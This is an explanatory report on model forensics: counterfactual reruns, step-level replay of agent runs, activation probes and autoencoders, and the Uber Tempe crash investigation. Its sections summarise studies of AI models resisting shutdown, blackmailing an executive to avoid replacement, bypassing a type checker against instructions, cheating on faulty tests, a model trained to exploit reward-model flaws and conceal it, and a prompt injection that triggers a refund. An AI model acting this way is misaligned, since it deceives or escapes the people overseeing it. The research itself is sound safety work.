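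Recomputing activations is easier than getting a model to write the same answer again. The software can feed the recorded tokens back into the model, so a rounding difference can't change the text. Even on a different type of GPU, the activations would normally be close to the originals. An exact copy of the serving stack matters more when an investigator wants the model to generate its own continuation from some point in the trace.

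### What developers have promised to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models and, from then on, of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step. Keeping models available to customers is much more expensive, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer, so the company retires old ones. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

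When Anthropic pledged to preserve model weights, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the pledge went beyond anything at other AI labs, but that practical access to old models still needed work. A decision can't be rerun with weights that nobody can use, like those OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's reasons for its pledge include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare, but not incident investigation. The pledge does not mention the serving software, customers' logs or access for outside investigators. It may also leave out some models that matter to an investigation. For example, it would cover the unreleased research model in Anthropic's own incidents only if that model's internal use counted as significant.

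A bank that rents a Claude model would therefore have to ask Anthropic to run the old version, and the pledge does not oblige Anthropic to agree. If the bank instead ran an open model on its own computers, it could store the model's 140 GB, the serving software and a record of the hardware.

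## What do reruns with one thing changed reveal?

An exact rerun of the bank's refusal would only repeat it, so finding the cause means changing one thing and seeing whether the outcome changes too. Suppose an investigator reads the agents' trace and suspects the misread income. They restart the application just after the document agent's step, 100 times with the income left at 31,000 euros and 100 times with it changed to 41,000. If the agents refuse the loan in 90 of the unedited runs and 10 of the edited ones, the misread income caused most of the refusals in the unedited runs.

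The investigator has to repeat both versions because a language model chooses its words partly at random. One edited run that ended in approval might have done so anyway. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the refusal rates with and without the edit, and each version ran $n$ times, the estimated effect and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$p_1 - p_0 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

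For rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 25 percentage points with 30 runs of each and about 4 points with 1,000. Anthropic used 30 responses per prompt edit in one recent project, enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

Thinking of a possible cause to test is often easy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) described odd behaviours to language models, left out the causes an earlier study had found, and asked for five guesses. For every model and behaviour, the known cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the other guesses presumably sounded plausible too, so a test is needed to tell which guess is right.

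Investigators who use this method to find out why a model did something worrying call their work model forensics. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that asks for approval before deletions should be enough, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter. The post calls an action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent.

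### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. This looked like a survival drive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated a similar set-up at Google DeepMind in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to enter a command repeatedly to get each new problem, then submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a message that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could never submit its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times:

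| Version of the test | Model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions to allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Instructions that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted the model as compliant only if it entered the command immediately. Anything else, including saving its results or looking around the files, counted as non-compliance, so the 7% figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

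The researchers got the idea for the decisive edit from the model's reasoning text. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. The researchers therefore told it which instruction mattered more. They also told it to keep entering the command, because it sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently because it believed this was how to accept a shutdown. The edit made two changes, and the second may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

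The same instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Palisade clarified its own instructions but still found some resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test and found it less effective than theirs, so the result depends on the exact wording of the instruction.

These results, especially those from the version with the replacement warning, are good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, but a weaker drive remains possible. A commenter on the post proposed that the model recognises that staying on helps it reach its goals, but gives this less weight than an explicit order. This would also produce 100% compliance after the edit. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could matter for a model that handles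 millions of tasks.

### One line in a blackmail prompt

A single instruction accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail in the scenario described earlier, in which an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

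Adding to the prompt can also raise the blackmail rate. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a test that added three permissive lines, including an instruction to use all available information, even personal information, to achieve the model's goals. In two fairly small models, the rate rose from 18% to 68% (Ministral 8B) and from 28% to 61% (Gemma 3 12B).

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend comparing such changes by their odds. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the rate by five. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so the ratio for Claude Opus 4.1 is

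$$\frac{0.86/0.14}{0.18/0.82} \approx 28$$

The same calculation gives about 10 for Ministral and 4 for Gemma.

Self-preservation may still have played a part in the blackmail, because the line prompts the model to think about its own survival and so may have brought out a preference that was already there. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation. A comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes Anthropic's original study, in which most models still blackmailed the executive when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same aims.

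Reruns can also be misread because of a statistical error that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Bad behaviour is rare in well-trained models, so researchers often adjust a scenario until it appears. Suppose they try 50 versions of a prompt, all with a threat to the model, and keep the one that produces the most blackmail. That version's high rate is partly due to luck and to incidental details that encourage blackmail, so almost any later edit, including removing the threat, will tend to lower it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the 2025 blackmail research openly listed adjustments of this kind. A fall from 86% to 18% is probably too large for circular analysis to explain fully, but removing a different line of similar length would be a useful comparison.

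### Twelve factors at once

To avoid this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and on randomly chosen models. They then measured 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces, with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. In one workplace, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

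Six of the factors would matter to a model that was strategically pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to replace it or the chance that its action would succeed. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, would not. The researchers set all 12 at random in each run and fitted the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $p$ is the probability of an action that people would disapprove of, $b$ is a baseline, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the contribution of factor $i$. The strategic and non-strategic factors turned out to explain the behaviour about equally well. Among the largest effects were those of giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, and telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of.

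This formula adds up the factors' separate contributions, but factors can also affect each other. Aditya and Gerson, working in the MATS research programme, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email to investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client, in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. Removing the ethical content from the file lowered this to 35%, and removing several other factors as well lowered it to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but lowered the rate after the stronger factors were gone, so an investigator who changed only the country would have wrongly concluded that it had no effect.

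### Kimi and the type checker

Investigators can also use reruns to test what a proposed motive predicts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an older model in the same family, had to add an automatic type checker to a software library and save the change. A type checker looks for places where a program uses the wrong kind of data, such as text instead of a number. The library already contained many such errors, so the checker blocked the save until somebody fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the checker, against its instructions.

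The model's reasoning text often described fixing the errors as a lot of work. If the amount of work led the model to use workarounds instead, fewer errors should mean fewer workarounds. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly, as predicted.

The model might also have misunderstood the task and thought it shouldn't fix the errors. To test this, the investigators described the situation in the third person and asked what should happen. If the model had misunderstood, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. Asking in the third person made sense because the model's answers can depend on whose conduct it is judging. In a different test, mentioned in a comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the same model called reading a secret file legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when asked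 about it in the third person.

To test whether the model was concealing its workaround, the investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the workaround, so a model that was concealing it should choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors. The investigators found no sign of this.

The evidence for reluctance is fairly strong, because the prediction about the number of errors could easily have failed. The evidence against concealment is weaker, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or known that it was disobeying but been unwilling to cover it up. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the same case, says that such confounds limit confidence that the model did not believe it was going against the user's wishes.

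Open disclosure would be better evidence than a failure to hide. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a programming test in which one of the automatic checks contradicted the correct solution. The later model Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to satisfy the faulty check, but in 70 of those 83 it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the check. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs and never explained the conflict. In 200 earlier written dilemmas, Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut and Gemini chose one only twice, which suggests that a model's answers about what it should do are poor predictors of its behaviour.

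### Scoring the steps of an agent run

All these experiments changed a model's instructions or surroundings. Investigators can also change individual steps of an agent run to find out which ones affected the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that can draw a step's action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model. The tool then runs the agent forward many times and measures how often the bad outcome occurs.

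Shah relies mainly on redrawing an action, because this needs no judgement about what the correct action would have been. But every later step normally gets new random draws too. Mahale's four-step chain, introduced earlier, shows the consequences in numbers.

Each step in the chain produces a 0 or a 1. An idle opening step flips a coin, and nothing else uses the result. A retrieval step flips another coin, which stands for finding favourable or unfavourable information. An idle middle step flips a third coin that nothing uses. Finally, a tool call gets a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. If $u$ is below 0.9, it copies the retrieval's result, and otherwise it does the opposite. The outcome is the average of the two steps that matter:

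$$y = 0.5\,a_{\text{retrieval}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{tool}}$$

In the recorded run, the retrieval produced a 1, $u$ was 0.77, and the tool call copied the 1, so $y = 1$.

An investigator can measure the effect of step $k$ in two ways. With fresh randomness, it is

$$E_{\text{fresh}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ \text{new } u_{>k}\,\bigr] - y$$

and with the original randomness reused, it is

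$$E_{\text{reused}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ \text{original } u_{>k}\,\bigr] - y$$

Here $a_k'$ is a new draw of the step's action, and $u_{>k}$ stands for the random draws of all the later steps.

With fresh randomness, the idle opening step gets the same score as the retrieval, because redrawing that step also redraws the retrieval. With the original randomness, the opening step's score is zero. Redrawing the retrieval still gives a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, and the tool call copies the result because $u$ is still 0.77. The retrieval's effect therefore remains −0.50.

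| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Idle opening step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Idle middle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that, with fresh randomness, the opening step and the retrieval have equal scores in every run of this chain, so more reruns would not tell them apart.

### Why a decisive step can score zero

Reusing the randomness gives every idle step a score of zero, but a step that isn't idle can also score zero. Suppose $u$ had been 0.95. The tool call would then have reversed the retrieval's 1 to a 0, and the outcome would have been $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. If the investigator redraws the retrieval and gets a 0, the tool call produces a 1, and the outcome is 0.5 again. The retrieval's effect is exactly zero because its direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel out.

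This happens whenever $u$ is at least 0.9, or in about one run in ten. Mahale found the condition in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. Fresh randomness doesn't solve the problem, since the expected outcome after a redraw is also 0.5.

The investigator can measure the retrieval's direct effect by holding the tool call at its original 0. The outcome is then 0.5 if the retrieval produces a 1 and 0 if it produces a 0, which averages 0.25, so the direct effect is −0.25. The two effects cancel exactly only when they have equal weight. If the retrieval counted for 0.6 and the tool call for 0.4, the retrieval's score without holding the tool call fixed would be −0.1 instead of zero.

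A step can also score zero because the model's action no longer varies at that step. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing it would produce the same action every time, even though that action determines half the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often a redraw changed the action. If it never did, a score of zero shows only that the experiment tested no alternative.

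### Where did the outcome become fixed?

Shah knew that rerunning steps with fresh randomness makes early ones seem to affect the result even when they did nothing, and so looked for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the last point at which a new decision could still have changed the result.

The rule works well on Shah's example of a customer service agent. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund, and writes a confirmation. The rule picks the decision, though someone reading the log might blame the step that issued the refund. That step only carried out the decision, so redrawing it would lead to the same refund.

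On Mahale's chain, the rule picks the tool call, but the retrieval usually has the largest effect when reruns reuse the same randomness. The tool call had a 10% chance of departing from the retrieval's result, so the outcome was not completely fixed until that call, even though the retrieval's result made most of the difference. An engineer who wants to add a final check before money leaves the bank needs to know where the outcome became fixed, but repairing the source of a wrong decision requires knowing which step made the difference.

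The result of Shah's rule can also depend on the number of reruns. In ten reruns, there is about a 35% chance that the tool call never changes its action. Its measured effect would then be zero, and the rule would move on to an earlier step.

Some failures need two mistakes, such as a misread payslip and a missed check. In a simulated case like this, Shah used Shapley values to divide the blame. The figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so redrawing both gives a failure rate of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Keeping both mistakes gives a rate of 1, which leaves 0.91 to divide. As with the lender's two features, each step's share averages what it adds with and without the other:

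$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing for a third step that played no part.

In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrected versions of a step, and the software reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction leads to success. This helps find a repair, but many steps can count as responsible. In the loan example, changing the final "refuse" to "approve" would fix the outcome just as correcting the payslip would, even though the decision agent had applied the bank's rule correctly.

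### Edits that create impossible cases

An edited run may create a situation that is unlikely to occur in a normal run. For instance, holding the tool call at 1 while setting the retrieval to 0 creates a combination that the chain would produce only one time in ten. In the loan example, suppose the document agent had also saved its wrong figure to the applicant's file. If the investigator corrects only the message to the other agents, those agents will read 41,000 euros in the message and 31,000 in the file, and may refuse the loan because the figures conflict.

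Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) say in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the right edit depends on the question. Changing only the message measures the effect of what the agents read. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the investigator must either restart before it happened or correct both the message and the file.

Even a correction with the right content can change more than the investigator intended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from models' own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If an investigator inserts a doubt as a user's message when it would have arisen in the model's own reasoning, both its source and its content may affect the result.

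### Tests, live services and bad copies

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini's output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, and in 89% of the few non-compliant runs with them. It may have treated the exercise as a puzzle. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle about equally often whether or not it had mentioned a possible test. This is reassuring, but they could sort the runs only by what the model wrote, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

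An investigator can restore the agents' files before a rerun but can't return a credit agency or a website to its earlier state, or take back an email that somebody has already read. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model imitate these live services, but the imitation could introduce differences of its own. Shah's demonstrations avoid the problem by using only simulated tools.

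Even when everything is on the investigator's own computer, restored copies of a saved state can agree with one another and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued five copies of each with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. After the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

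An investigator should therefore first rerun the case unedited and compare it with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's, reported a measured rate of agreement suited to its claims. In their own test, the final grade never changed, so checking only the grade would have missed the differences between runs. They did not measure whether such differences affect a real model's behaviour.

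### Several motives for one action

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* says the central difficulty of model forensics is that "behavior underdetermines motivation". Researchers usually respond by looking for a situation in which the candidate motives would lead to different behaviour. Aditya and Gerson did this by changing who would receive the funding email. If ethical concern were Kimi K2.5's only motive, it should have disclosed the surveillance at similar rates to everyone, or perhaps most often to people who could act on it. It disclosed the surveillance 88% of the time when writing to the company's board, but only 29% of the time to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords.

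The rates were highest for people with money at stake in the company, which rules out ethical concern as the only motive. But the pattern fits either a motive to protect those people from a loss or a belief that the law required disclosure to them. In its own justifications, the model endorsed many motives at once.

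## What do internal states and training records add?

Rerunning a system with a changed input shows whether the change alters the output. An investigator has to examine the system's internal states to find out how it got from input to output. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can interpret those states.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated. The car's log held more than sensor data and driving commands. It also recorded intermediate results, including what kind of object the software took the woman to be and where it expected that object to go:

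| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
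| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, but it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The rules it used to predict an object's path from its label explain the delay. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to work out a direction, so after most label changes it predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

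When an object kept the same label, the software predicted its path from its recent positions and a goal typical of that kind of object. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane, so keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had some history and still predicted the wrong path. A pedestrian label might have helped, but the software never applied one, and it had no built-in goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

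The log also shows that after the software recognised the danger, it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. But Uber had changed several parts of the software by then, so the simulation doesn't show which change made the difference.

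The investigators could explain the wrong path because the labels had plain meanings and people had written the rules that used them. The log doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. On that point, the NTSB notes that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

### Reading activations

When a language model assesses a loan, each layer passes on a list of perhaps 8,192 numbers for each token. The bank can store or recompute these numbers, but none of them is labelled. Researchers have developed several ways to interpret them.

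A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The bank could collect the activations $h$ from 1,000 applications, mark which applicants were under thirty, and fit a weighted sum of the activations, the same kind of formula as the simple classifier described earlier. If the probe predicts age well on new applications, the activations contain information about age. A probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only what somebody thought to look for and had examples of.

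A sparse autoencoder does not need marked examples. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. A person or, often, another language model then names each feature from the passages in which it is strongest. The dictionary may lack a feature for the concept that matters, and the names are interpretations.

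Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces sentences instead. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activations $h$ into a short text, and the other turns the text back into activations $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

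$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, but it still contains many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the input, because nobody has a separate record of what a model was "thinking" to compare the other claims with.

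An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as whether they represent the input as a possible test. Asking questions is convenient, but a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, the oracles' scores changed by up to 10%. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

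### Present or decisive

A probe may find the applicant's age in the activations of the bank's model even if the refusal doesn't depend on age. The application states the age, so the activations would probably hold some trace of it either way.

To test that, an engineer can change the activations and let the model continue. In a method called steering, the engineer adds a chosen direction $\Delta$ with strength $\alpha$:

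$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's text already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as $\Delta$. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

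An experiment with numbers gives better evidence, because the edit did not contain the answer it produced. A user asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

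Where a concept appears in the trace also matters. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of the correct sum, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's text referred to deception, but only where the model was writing its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features indicated that it had computed 491 while processing the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the calculator's.

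Steering alone can't establish what caused a particular decision. If increasing an "age" feature makes the bank's model refuse more people, the feature can cause refusals, but it may have been inactive when the model refused the applicant from 3 March.

### Finding a planted motive

Researchers can check these tools most easily on a model whose behaviour has a hidden cause that they planted themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They added invented documents to its training data, including a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 such flaws, one of which was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

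Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, like an ordinary customer, and failed. This supports giving investigators more than query access, but there were only four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison also can't show which of the two they needed. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this earlier work depended crucially on the training data.

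In their own experiment, the researchers separated the effects of internal states and training records by giving the same task to AI agents with different sets of tools. Agents that could talk to the model and use a natural-language autoencoder sometimes found the root cause without any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found that the autoencoder's text described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

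This success warrants caution. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the fictional paper. It is hard to know how much of its text came from the activations rather than from those weights. A version that read a later layer produced text about individual habits but not about reward models. The researchers had also adjusted the grading to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

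Agents with only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost at once. Agents with the complete data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

### CHIVE

A planted motive may be unusually easy to detect, because it can appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. Faults that nobody planted are often caused by something ordinary in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* therefore tested the tools on unplanted behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on real users' prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find what causes it.

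In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The input called `max` was not the maximum, and `randomNum(10, 2)` returned values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names caused this kind of mistake, which Gemma made in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs `a` and `b`.

The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times, but they could not run the edit.

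The results below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
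| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and with more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model that cannot generate text for use in a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's output gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate of how likely the edit was to help.

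In another case, the autoencoder's text led Opus to the wrong conclusion. Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The autoencoder's text described lists of famous streamers, so Opus judged that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

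The autoencoder's output suggests why it didn't help overall. It usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the transcript, but it explicitly stated the causal link between them for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The output also tended to push Opus towards predicting no effect, which lowered accuracy on edits that changed the behaviour from 73% to 63% and raised it on the others from 74% to 81%.

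This is strong evidence about the tools' value for one purpose, but the researchers point out that the purpose is artificial, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They needed causes that a prompt edit could confirm, and most of the behaviours were fairly simple. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one of the researchers says the tools seem most promising where behavioural tests are hard. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it silently suspects it is being tested. Checking this would require a convincing fake opportunity to kill someone, which would be difficult to build.

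Some evidence suggests that the tools can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test awareness in their autoencoder's text for more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model had never voiced a suspicion. The signs tended to become rarer when prompts were rewritten to look more realistic. This is consistent with the signs reflecting a real internal state, but it does not show that the state changed what the model did.

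Anthropic uses similar tools in its published safety assessments of new models. According to the company's summary of *Would this change your answer?*, a statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions otherwise. The summary recommends treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

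Asking a model about itself may not be an easier way to explain its behaviour. In one study, researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same facts about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other did, so there was no sign that it could draw on private knowledge of its own workings. An earlier study of the same two models, which used planted hints, did find such an advantage.

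### Two analysts, two circuits

Some researchers try to identify the whole mechanism behind a behaviour by looking for a circuit, the set of connections inside the network that produces it. If a bank or regulator relied on such an explanation, another competent analyst should reach a compatible one.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using a much-studied task. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as how to switch off part of the network and how to score what remains. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its most important layers and its size, of the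 kind a provider might file under the AI Act.

If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to statement $c$, the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

When ten analyses split six to four, the share of pairs that support different statements is $1 - (30+12)/90$, or 53%. In Mahale's experiment, it was 73.2%. There, 41.1% of the analyses supported the most common statement, that the behaviour was in the early layers, and 28.5% supported the second most common, that it was in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

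The 73.2% rate includes disagreements about circuit size, which may matter little to a reader who wants to know where the behaviour comes from. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of the pairs still differed on which parts of the model were involved. The rate for random circuits of equal size was 38%, so the method does better than chance. The choice of how to score circuits had the most influence, but agreeing on it in advance only lowered the original rate from 73.2% to 59.4%.

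These results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that they hold for larger models. They also concern circuits that software selects automatically. OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, described earlier, had stronger experimental support, but it came from a model trained specially to make such circuits easy to find.

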